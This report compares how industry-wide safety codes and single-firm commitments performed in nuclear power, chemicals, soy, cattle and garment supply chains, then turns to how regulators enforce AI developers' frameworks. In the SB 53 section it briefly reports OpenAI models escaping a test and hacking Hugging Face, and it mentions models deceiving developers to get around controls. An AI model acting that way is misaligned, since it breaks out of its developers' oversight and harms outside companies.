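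The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the utilities it insures, covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Because the utilities own the insurer, they share the cost of a careless member's accident, which gives them a financial reason to want strict inspections. Some people have proposed a similar mutual for AI developers.

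The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backs INPO. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally deals with a weak plant in private, but King and Lenox note that it has twice shown its assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator mattered. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, blaming the company's management, and the chairman and the president soon left. INPO probably helped to ensure that the response went beyond disciplining a few operators.

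### Why INPO's effect is hard to measure

The nuclear industry's record since 1980 is impressive. A typical reactor then had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of operation, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Over roughly the same period, plants went from producing less than 60% of their maximum output to about 90%. These figures are indirect evidence of safety, but meltdowns are too rare to provide a useful measure, and an automatic shutdown usually means that something has gone wrong.

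Much else changed at the same time, though. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency procedures, and operators gained experience. Utilities closed some of their worst plants. From the late 1990s, many states let power companies compete, which gave owners a stronger reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns. In a 2014 study, Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse at the plants utilities sold during this change, and improved on some measures.

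The method that researchers used for Responsible Care can't separate these causes, because every American nuclear utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem arises generally with codes that nearly all firms in an industry adopt at once. Researchers could instead test whether INPO's inspections work by checking if plants improved faster after a bad grade, but the confidentiality that makes the inspections frank also hides the grades from outsiders.

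INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up for years without INPO or the NRC noticing. The case shows that two sets of inspectors can miss the same problem, though it does not show that inspections are useless.

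Rees describes in detail how INPO's inspections led to changes at particular plants, so INPO probably improved safety. The evidence does not show how much it would have achieved without the NRC.

### When firms keep their promises

ISO 14001 is an international standard for systems that manage environmental risks. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, check its own performance and correct its failures, but it sets no limit on pollution. An outside auditor certifies that the system is in place.

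Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) compared certified and uncertified plants among more than 3,000 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. After correcting for which plants sought certification, they found that certified ones spent less time in violation of the law. A management system could well have this effect, since some violations come from missed tests and forgotten paperwork. But a plant can obey the law more often without being safer, and the result depends on how well they corrected for selection. Li and colleagues cite later work by Michael Toffel, who also found that certified plants improved, with early adopters benefiting more.

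ISO 14001 certificates were associated with better performance and Responsible Care's were not, perhaps because plants that choose an audit are readier to act on it than plants whose trade association orders one. The certificate's value to customers may also matter. In 1999, Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would need ISO 14001 certificates, and Ford would not accept Responsible Care's own reviews as a substitute. The ISO studies also may not have fully removed selection bias. The 2005 certification rule is the better experiment, so its disappointing result deserves more weight.

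Jodi Short and Toffel (2010) studied promises that individual plants made to the government. An EPA programme offered companies lower penalties if they found and reported their own violations, which committed them to policing themselves. Short and Toffel followed plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones improved.

Plants were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves if regulators often inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it after a regulator explicitly threatened them, perhaps because they were only trying to avoid trouble. Plants with a history of violations were the least likely to follow through, so self-policing worked worst for the plants that most needed to improve. Because it worked best where inspectors were already active, it is a poor replacement for inspection.

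These were promises by single plants, not an industry code, so they suggest that a firm may sign either kind of commitment sincerely and still neglect it if nobody is watching.

### What the successful codes had in common

The clearest comparison is within Responsible Care, because the accident and pollution codes applied to the same companies and had the same weak enforcement. Training and pressure from colleagues may be enough where a safeguard pays for itself, as accident prevention often does. Other safeguards need someone who can make non-compliance more expensive than compliance.

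Independent audits alone don't make members safer. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had them from 2005 and showed no measurable improvement. Auditors also need to check the right things. The chemical industry's early reviewers checked whether a company had a written plan, while inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) watch people work.

An audit has more effect when someone with power over the firm acts on the result. For nuclear utilities, that could be an insurer or the NRC, and for chemical distributors it was the companies that supplied them. King, who helped to expose Responsible Care's failings, thinks industry codes can work under such conditions. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, usually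 have outsiders check compliance, and let members revise the rules as conditions change.

INPO had almost every advantage at once, so its record can't show which ones were essential. It had few members, expert inspectors, an insurer that used its grades and a regulator that could close plants. Its members also had little reason to hide their problems from each other, because in 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly and could pass the cost of safety on to their customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so they would find it much harder to be that open with each other.

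## Which worked better where both were tried in one industry?

In Brazilian soy farming and Bangladeshi clothing factories, shared schemes achieved more than companies' separate promises. Neither comparison is clean, because the shared schemes also had more public pressure behind them and, in some respects, an easier job. The Brazilian evidence is stronger because satellites recorded changes in the forest inside and outside each scheme.

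### One ban for nearly the whole soy trade

In 2006, Greenpeace linked three American grain traders to the destruction of the Amazon rainforest. McDonald's and Wal-Mart then decided to stop using soy from newly cleared Amazon land, which put pressure on the traders, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Study shows Brazil's Soy Moratorium still needed to preserve Amazon* (2015). In July 2006, two trade associations that together handled 90% of Amazon soy announced the Amazon Soy Moratorium. Their members would not buy soy grown on land cleared after that month, a cutoff they later moved to July 2008.

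A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies runs the checks. Every year it maps the soy fields, compares them with the government's satellite record of deforestation and uses a public land registry to identify the farms. It then gives all the traders one list of farms to avoid. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the monitored area was equivalent to 98% of the region's soy land in the 2018/19 season.

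Farmers largely complied with the soy moratorium. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) reports that nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium, but only about 1% did by 2014. Farmers still planted another 13,000 km² of soy, mostly on old pasture. In the Cerrado, the neighbouring savannah where the moratorium did not apply, between 11% and 23% of each year's new soy replaced native vegetation.

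The same researchers found that 627 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso had cleared forest illegally, while traders had excluded only 115 for breaking the Moratorium. They infer from this that farmers respected the Moratorium more than the law. But the Moratorium covers only the soy fields, while the law covers the whole farm, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle and still sell soy to every trader.

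### How much of the decline the ban explains

Deforestation in the Amazon was already falling in 2006, and the government was punishing illegal clearing more severely. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) used two comparisons to separate the moratorium's effect from other causes of the decline.

The first comparison was between the Amazon and the nearby Cerrado. On land suitable for soy, annual deforestation in the Amazon fell from 3.2% of the forest before the ban to 1.1% afterwards, a drop of 2.1 percentage points. In the Cerrado it fell from 2.7% to about 1.3%, a drop of 1.4 points, so the Amazon's drop was 0.7 points larger.

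Tougher policing across the Amazon might explain some of that. To check, the researchers made the same comparison on land unsuitable for soy, where the ban should have made little difference, and the Amazon's advantage was only about 0.1 points. They estimated the ban's effect at 0.66 points a year using their full model, which also accounts for local conditions. That is 35% less deforestation than they would have expected without the ban, or 18,000 km² of forest saved over ten years, with a margin of error of 9,000 km². The ban accounts for about a quarter of the total decline in deforestation on soy-suitable land.

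Gollnow and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Gaps in adoption and implementation limit the current and potential effectiveness* that the ban cut direct deforestation for soy by 57%. Brandão, Cardoso and Garrett (2025) report in *Why has the Brazilian Cerrado been left behind by voluntary environmental policies?* that published estimates of the reduction in area range from 2,304 to 18,000 km². The estimates probably differ mainly because Heilmayr and colleagues count all clearing on land where soy could grow. That includes clearing by ranchers, who may have lost interest in new pasture once they could no longer hope to sell it to soy farmers.

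Some of the clearing may have moved elsewhere, which researchers call leakage. Heilmayr and colleagues looked for extra clearing just across the Cerrado boundary, in unmonitored parts of the Amazon and on the non-soy land of soy farms, and found no significant increase. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, used an economic simulation and concluded that 53% of the avoided deforestation moved elsewhere in Brazil and about 3% moved abroad. A simulation can detect leakage too dispersed to show in satellite data, but it depends on assumptions about how farmers respond to prices. If these rates applied to the whole decade, the 18,000 km² of forest saved would shrink to about 8,000 km².

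### Separate pledges in the Cerrado

Several large traders promised to stop buying soy from newly cleared land anywhere, including the Cerrado, but each was responsible for carrying out its own promise. Mongabay's *To be effective, zero-deforestation pledges need a critical mass, study shows* (2022) reports that seven companies with about two-thirds of the Cerrado soy market had made such pledges but had not applied them to their full supply chains. Gollnow and colleagues calculate that the pledges could have cut deforestation for soy in the Cerrado by 46% if the companies had made them work as well as the Moratorium.

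The traders had weaker reasons to act in the Cerrado, whether jointly or alone, so the lack of a joint agreement does not explain the whole difference. Brandão and colleagues interviewed 26 people, most of them from the industry. In 2006, Europe bought 64% of Brazil's exported soymeal and 38% of its soybeans, and traders feared losing those customers. When talks about the Cerrado began in 2017, China was buying 83% of the exported soybeans and the European Union less than a tenth. European buyers threatened a boycott but never carried it out.

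A ban would also have cost more in the Cerrado. When the Moratorium began, soy already covered more than eight times as much land there as in the Amazon, and the law generally lets Cerrado farmers clear 65–80% of their property, compared with 20% in the rainforest. The traders considered a joint ban there and rejected it. The same lack of pressure probably explains why they made no joint agreement and why they neglected their own pledges.

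### Cattle agreements that covered part of the market

Brazil's meatpackers made two kinds of promise in 2009. Individual companies signed legally binding settlements with federal prosecutors, agreeing not to buy cattle from illegally cleared land. The four largest also signed a joint pledge with Greenpeace, known as the G4 agreement, which ruled out cattle from any newly cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. Each of the four built its own monitoring system.

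The promises changed what the signatories bought. Gibbs, Munger and colleagues (2015), in *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?*, traced purchases by four slaughterhouses in the state of Pará owned by JBS, one of the G4 companies. The share of supplying ranches that had recently cleared forest fell from 36% in 2009 to 4% in 2013. The share of purchases from ranches in the land registry rose from 2% to 96%, although registration had been compulsory since 2006.

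But ranchers could easily get around the agreements. A calf may live on several ranches before slaughter, and JBS checked only the last one. A rancher could raise cattle on cleared land and move them to a compliant ranch just before the sale, or sell them to a slaughterhouse that did no checks. Ranchers told the researchers that moving cattle before the sale was common and that they saw nothing wrong with it.

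Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017), in *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage*, found that the agreements had no average effect on forest around the signatories' slaughterhouses by the end of 2014. Ranches that joined the registry early lost about 6% less forest, but ranches that joined later lost correspondingly more. Deforestation had fallen among JBS's suppliers but not in the region as a whole.

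Over a longer period, the G4 agreement seems to have saved some forest. Levy, Cammelli and colleagues (2023), in *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon could be halved*, compared places where the G4 companies had larger and smaller market shares. They estimate that the agreement cut cattle-driven deforestation by 15%, or 7,000 ± 4,000 km², between 2010 and 2018. If every meatpacker had adopted and carried out an effective pledge, the reduction could have been 51%. The G4 companies had only 26% of the market in Pará, the state with the most deforestation, according to a passage from the study quoted by Re Soil Foundation (2023).

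The prosecutors' settlements suggest that single-firm commitments can work better when they are legally binding. Da Mata, Dotta and Severnini (2026), in *Industrial Activity, State Capacity, and Deforestation*, found that new slaughterhouses normally led to deforestation nearby, but not where an existing slaughterhouse had already signed a settlement. They also cite prosecutors' figures showing irregularities in about 4% of cattle purchases by audited signatories and 52% by companies that had not signed. The purchase figures are weaker evidence, because companies with clean suppliers have the least to fear from signing.

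### Why coverage and a common list matter

If traders with 90% of the market refuse to buy from cleared fields, a farmer who clears one has to find one of the few remaining buyers, who may be far away or offer a low price. The farmer will probably decide that clearing isn't worth it. If the traders who refuse have only 26% of the market, the farmer can sell to someone else at almost no cost. Each trader that joins therefore makes the others' refusal more effective, so the same effort protects less forest when a company acts alone than when it acts with its competitors.

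Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant reduction in deforestation where the Moratorium applied but the working group did not monitor the fields and farms were not in the registry. Annual deforestation fell by about 1.1 percentage points with either monitoring or registration, and by 1.5 points with both. The registry had no effect without the Moratorium. A common list also means that a farm rejected by one trader can't simply sell to another, and that traders share the cost of one system.

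| Promise | Form | Market covered | Who monitored | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium | Industry framework | 90% of Amazon soy trade | A joint working group | 35% less deforestation on soy-suitable land, 2006–2016 |
| G4 cattle agreement | Joint pledge | 26% in Pará, over twice that in other states | Each company | 15% less cattle-driven deforestation, 2010–2018 |
| Cerrado soy pledges | Single-firm commitments | About two-thirds | Each company, if at all | Companies did not fully carry them out |
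| Indonesian palm oil pledges | Single-firm commitments | Most refining capacity | Each company | None beyond the general decline, 2018–2020 |

The last row comes from Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance*. Plantations linked to companies with pledges cut their annual deforestation from about 7% to 0.5%, but plantations linked to companies without pledges made almost the same cut, which the researchers attribute to economic conditions and government policy. This comparison may understate the effect of the pledges, because plantations often sell to several buyers, and a plantation whose main buyer had no pledge may have had another buyer with one.

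Coverage could explain the whole gap between soy and cattle. Levy and colleagues' estimate for cattle if every meatpacker had joined is 51%, which exceeds the 35% for soy. However, their figure assumes that reluctant companies would have performed as well as the G4, and its margin of error runs from 23% to 79%. Soy is also easier to police, because satellites can monitor a fixed field while cattle move around, and because a few traders buy and finance most of the crop. But middlemen weaken the soy scheme too. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* reports that farmers grew 882 km² of soy in 2018 on land cleared after the cut-off date, and identifies indirect purchases as a key route to market for such soy.

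### The Moratorium's members left together

The ban was effective because the soy traders acted together, but this also gave its opponents a single target. Farmers had long objected that the Moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law. *Sustainable soy* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) reports that the main soy-growing states passed laws withdrawing tax benefits from companies that took part, and that Brazilian authorities were also investigating the traders under competition law. On 25 December 2025, the largest buyers announced that they planned to leave, according to Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026).

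In August 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws and confirmed that the voluntary pact was constitutional. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) cites a study in *Science* estimating that the end of the pact could cause up to 14,000 km² of deforestation over ten years. That would undo much of what the ban had saved, even on the higher estimates. A trader can still keep its own no-deforestation policy, but the suppliers it rejects could sell to someone else, as those rejected by the meatpackers could.

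### What Nike's inspectors achieved alone

Clothing brands began with individual promises. Nike wrote a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1992, after reports of low pay and poor conditions, and later sent inspectors to check wages, working hours, health and safety. Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause (2007) obtained the results for more than 800 factories in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. On average, factories met about 65% of the requirements in Nike's most detailed audit. At almost 80% of suppliers, conditions had stayed the same or worsened.

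Factories scored better in countries that enforced their laws well, so governments deserved some of the credit. Locke, Qin and Brause also found that inspections worked better when Nike helped suppliers plan production and improve quality. A factory that has to rush a late order will break the overtime limit however often someone inspects it. Nike's code did not address the brand's own part in causing such rushes.

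A brand that acts alone also has limited power over a factory it shares with competitors. If Nike buys 10% of a factory's output and threatens to leave unless the owner makes an expensive repair, the owner may prefer to lose the order. If the owner gives in, the other brands free-ride on Nike's pressure.

### The Accord and the Alliance

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had previously visited two of its factories under a code that European retailers shared, but the code did not require them to check whether the building was sound. The problem therefore lay partly in what the joint audits covered, as well as in brands acting separately.

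Within three weeks, brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with two international trade union federations. More than 200 companies joined, most of them European. They agreed to let independent engineers inspect their suppliers' factories, with the results made public. They also agreed to make sure the factories could afford the repairs and to stop buying from any that refused to cooperate. Brands and unions had equal votes on the steering committee, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. The unions brought two cases, and in 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories.

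Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies rejected those terms and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. It used a similar engineering standard, and its members also agreed to drop factories that failed to make repairs. But the companies ran it without giving unions an equal say or a right to arbitration.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200 | Just under 30 |
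| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Control | Brands and unions equally | Mainly brands |
| Repairs reported complete | About 85% in May 2018 | 93% in December 2018 |
| After five years | Continued under new agreements | Closed |

The repair rates do not show that the Alliance did better. The Accord had more factories, and its rate also reached about 90% by the end of 2018. Both schemes dropped factories that refused to make repairs, which raises the average. If nine factories have each finished 95% of their repairs and a tenth has finished 20%, the average is 87.5%. Expelling the tenth raises the average to 95% without any further repairs.

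Labour groups accused the Alliance of being too generous to its suppliers. In 2016, they examined factories that belonged to both schemes and found that the Alliance described most of them as on track. The Accord's published reports showed that almost all of these "on track" factories were behind schedule on some repairs. The groups were not neutral, because they had helped to create the Accord, but anyone could check the reports they used.

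Both schemes were collective, so comparing them gives better evidence about the value of a binding contract than about the value of acting together. The similar repair rates suggest that the threat of losing many customers at once led to much of the repair work in both. The contract may have mattered more for how long the scheme lasted. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while the Accord's signatories agreed on a successor and later extended the model to Pakistan.

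### Did workers become safer?

Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath (2023) used Bangladesh's labour force surveys to compare garment workers with workers in other industries before and after the Rana Plaza collapse. Working conditions in the garment industry improved by 0.8 standard deviations relative to the others, a large change. This estimate includes the effects of everything that happened after the collapse, including a 77% rise in the industry's minimum wage and new labour laws, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the two schemes.

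Laura Boudreau (2024) ran an experiment on one part of the Alliance's work. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many ignored it. Boudreau randomly chose which of 84 Alliance suppliers would face enforcement of this rule first. The factories chosen to go first complied more with the law and became slightly safer by objective measures, with no detectable harm to wages, employment or productivity. Because the Alliance acted for all its members, the experiment can't show whether one brand could have achieved the same.

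The nearest thing to a comparison group is the roughly 1,500 factories that did not supply members of either scheme and came under a government programme instead. By the end of 2018, they had made less than half of the required repairs. They faced the same laws and publicity, which suggests that pressure from buyers made a difference. But many were smaller and poorer than the factories that sold to famous brands, and would have found the repairs harder to pay for.

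Comparing the Accord with Nike's audits exaggerates the benefit of acting together, because the schemes had different tasks. A factory installs a fire door once and an engineer can easily check it, while managers can break overtime limits every week and falsify the records. The Accord did much less about pay and the pressure to produce quickly. Mark Anner, who studies labour relations, reported in 2018 that the price American importers paid for Bangladeshi cotton trousers had fallen by about 13% since the collapse, which left factory owners with less money for wages or repairs. The Accord also missed dangers outside its remit. Its engineers were not checking boilers in 2017, when one exploded at a factory the Accord had inspected, killing 13 people.

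### The companies that moved first

A single company helped to start the Accord. In March 2012, a year before the Rana Plaza building collapsed, the American company PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed an earlier version with the unions. PVH's promise would take effect only if three other brands joined. The German retailer Tchibo signed that September, but Gap left the talks and announced its own fire safety programme. The agreement was still two signatures short when the building collapsed.

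PVH's promise did not by itself get any factories repaired. But because of it, a text acceptable to a large brand and the unions already existed in April 2013, so other companies could sign within weeks, while the public was still paying attention. McDonald's and Wal-Mart had a more immediate effect on soy because they were customers of the traders and could take their business elsewhere, whereas PVH could only ask its competitors to join.

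## How do regulators and courts hold firms to each?

The unions behind the Bangladesh Accord could take a clothing brand to arbitration because the brand had signed a contract with them. Few safety promises come with such a contract, so outsiders usually have to rely on regulators and courts. A regulator can write an industry's standard into its rules or accept compliance with the standard as proof that a firm has obeyed the law. A single firm's own promise is harder to enforce, unless a law requires the firm to keep it or the firm misleads people about it.

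### How American agencies turn a standard into law

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own. An agency may use something else if it finds such a standard impractical or in conflict with other law, but it must explain why to the White House's Office of Management and Budget. That office's Circular A-119 applies the preference to both regulation and government purchasing.

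Under OMB Circular A-119, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by consensus. One company's safety policy can't qualify as a consensus standard, however good it is. The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports probably don't either, because outsiders have no vote on them. Agencies may still use such documents but have no duty to prefer them. If the companies planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI gave outsiders a real say in writing its standards, those standards could qualify for that preference.

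An agency usually adopts a standard by incorporating it by reference. It proposes a rule that names the standard, invites comments, and publishes a final rule. The standard then binds firms as if the agency had written it out in full. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this with parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, so a utility that ignores those parts breaks federal law.

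An agency can incorporate only a particular edition of a standard into its rules. If the committee that wrote the standard later improves it, the old edition remains the law until the agency makes a new rule. This stops a private committee from suddenly changing firms' legal duties, but it works less well for AI models than for boilers because AI models change faster.

The 1995 act has so far mattered little for frontier AI, because it guides agencies that are already making rules or buying things and doesn't oblige anyone to regulate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that in 2026 the White House considered having the government review the most capable models before their release. The order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme.

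### Presumption of conformity in the EU

EU product laws set safety requirements in general terms and leave the details to standards, which the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A firm that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

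A firm may ignore a harmonised standard and prove its compliance another way, but that is more work, so many firms follow the standard. Suppose a law requires a product to be "appropriately" accurate and a harmonised standard specifies a test. A firm that uses this test only has to show that its product passed, while a firm that prefers its own test must first persuade the authorities that it measures the right thing.

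The AI Act was supposed to work this way for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards to be ready by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. Firms risked having to meet general requirements without knowing what the authorities would accept.

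The EU responded by delaying the requirements to wait for the committee's text they rely on. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Council of the EU gave its final approval in June 2026, and that the high-risk obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The later date is for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. Most of the obligations would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

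The delay did not affect general-purpose models, whose developers have had obligations under the Act since August 2025. Until a harmonised standard exists, following the code of practice is an accepted way for these developers to show compliance. The code gives them a little less protection than a standard would, because following it does not create a formal presumption of conformity.

### Signing the EU code, or refusing to

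Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code when it opened for signature in the summer of 2025. The European Commission now lists 21 signatories, including every leading American developer except Meta and xAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Apple, Nvidia and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed.

The European Commission judges signatories by the code and promises them "increased trust" because they are open about how they comply. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must take the developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion, so a 10% reduction for these commitments could save it €300 million.

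A developer outside the code has to justify its own measures. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) points out that it also gives up the legal certainty that signatories get. xAI can rely on the code for safety and security, but it has to make its own case on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused for the opposite reason. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). The second complaint has some support. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act contains relatively little about malicious use of AI agents, while the code requires extensive precautions against misuse. But the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code can be read as spelling out what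 that means.

The Act still applies to Meta, so the company has to decide for itself what the general wording requires and then defend its answer to officials who will have the code in mind. Not signing the code could make sense for a company that thinks it can comply more cheaply its own way. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how differently it will treat signatories and non-signatories.

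### California and New York enforce each firm's own policy

American states have instead had each developer write its own rules, which the state then enforces. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and noted that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into law. California did so with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

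California's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must address ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside evaluators and the security of model weights, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

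The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or submit a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith
- fails to report a serious safety incident
- breaks its own framework

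Nobody else can sue for these penalties. SB 53 also sets no minimum level of safety, and it mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the legislature observes that safety will partly depend on such care. Brookings therefore goes too far when it describes the law as turning debates about AI safety into a duty of care that courts can evaluate.

SB 53 is similarly hands-off about shared standards. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer doesn't have to adopt any of them, and one that explained why it had rejected them all would apparently comply. But if a developer commits in its framework to following a particular standard, ignoring that standard becomes a violation. A company can therefore make an industry framework enforceable against itself, but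 not against its rivals.

This approach can penalise the developer that makes the stricter promise. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model without an outside test, and another promises to use outside tests "where appropriate". If both release a model without one, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A developer can also weaken its policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, SB 53 therefore allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause as long as the company explained the change.

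Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that government agencies should be able to set formal standards and hold companies to them. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, preferred New York's original RAISE Act because it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. New York removed that rule in March 2026, when it rewrote the act to resemble SB 53.

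New York's rewritten act takes effect in January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten topics, and developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the department used that power to specify what a framework must contain, New York's law could become considerably stricter than California's.

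New York and California both reduced their penalties before finalizing their laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut both of its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California made the same cut, from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Even for the smallest company that the main duties cover, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer that expected to gain more than that from an early release could treat the penalty as a cost of doing business, although several violations would add up and a public lawsuit would hurt its reputation.

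| | EU, signatory of the code | EU, outside the code | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the safety measures | The code, with some choices left to the firm | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| What the authorities check | Whether the firm follows the code | Whether its measures satisfy the AI Act | Whether it follows its own framework and reports honestly | Whether it follows its own framework and reports honestly |
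| Who enforces | European Commission | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's Department of Financial Services can fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to register or to pay their share of the department's costs, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

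### The first tests of SB 53

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high risk for cyberattacks, and the group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards in case the model itself misbehaved. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The company told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

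A dispute like this is awkward for a court because the company accused of breaking the rule also wrote it. OpenAI knows best what it meant, but it also benefits from the looser reading. An industry-wide framework reduces this problem because no signatory can settle an ambiguity by saying what it meant.

SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a serious incident mostly requires death, injury or a realised catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition can therefore exclude an AI that breaks into another company's computers. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according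 to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Supporters see these laws as a first step. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while government verifies what they claim. But the law provides for little verification. California receives summaries, incident reports and whistleblower tips, and SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a model. CSIS reports that California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea, while Illinois required them in a similar law.

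### When a broken promise is deception

A firm can also get into legal trouble for misleading people about its safety practices, even if no law required the practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against a statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It presumes that claims about health and safety matter, and doesn't have to prove that the firm meant to deceive anyone.

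The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order, often lasting twenty years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2011, the agency accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' privacy, and the company settled by accepting an order, without paying a fine. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that order.

The same law covers claims about industry schemes. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, told the public that it rechecked every site each year. The FTC found that TRUSTe had skipped the check more than 1,000 times, and the company agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000. An AI developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit could face a similar case, as could the auditor.

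States have their own consumer protection laws, and some let private citizens sue. After Nike defended its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters, an activist, Marc Kasky, sued the company for false advertising. In 2002 California's highest court ruled that the law could apply to such statements. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, which went to a labour-monitoring group, so no court decided whether the statements were true. California voters have since narrowed the law, and private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property to sue.

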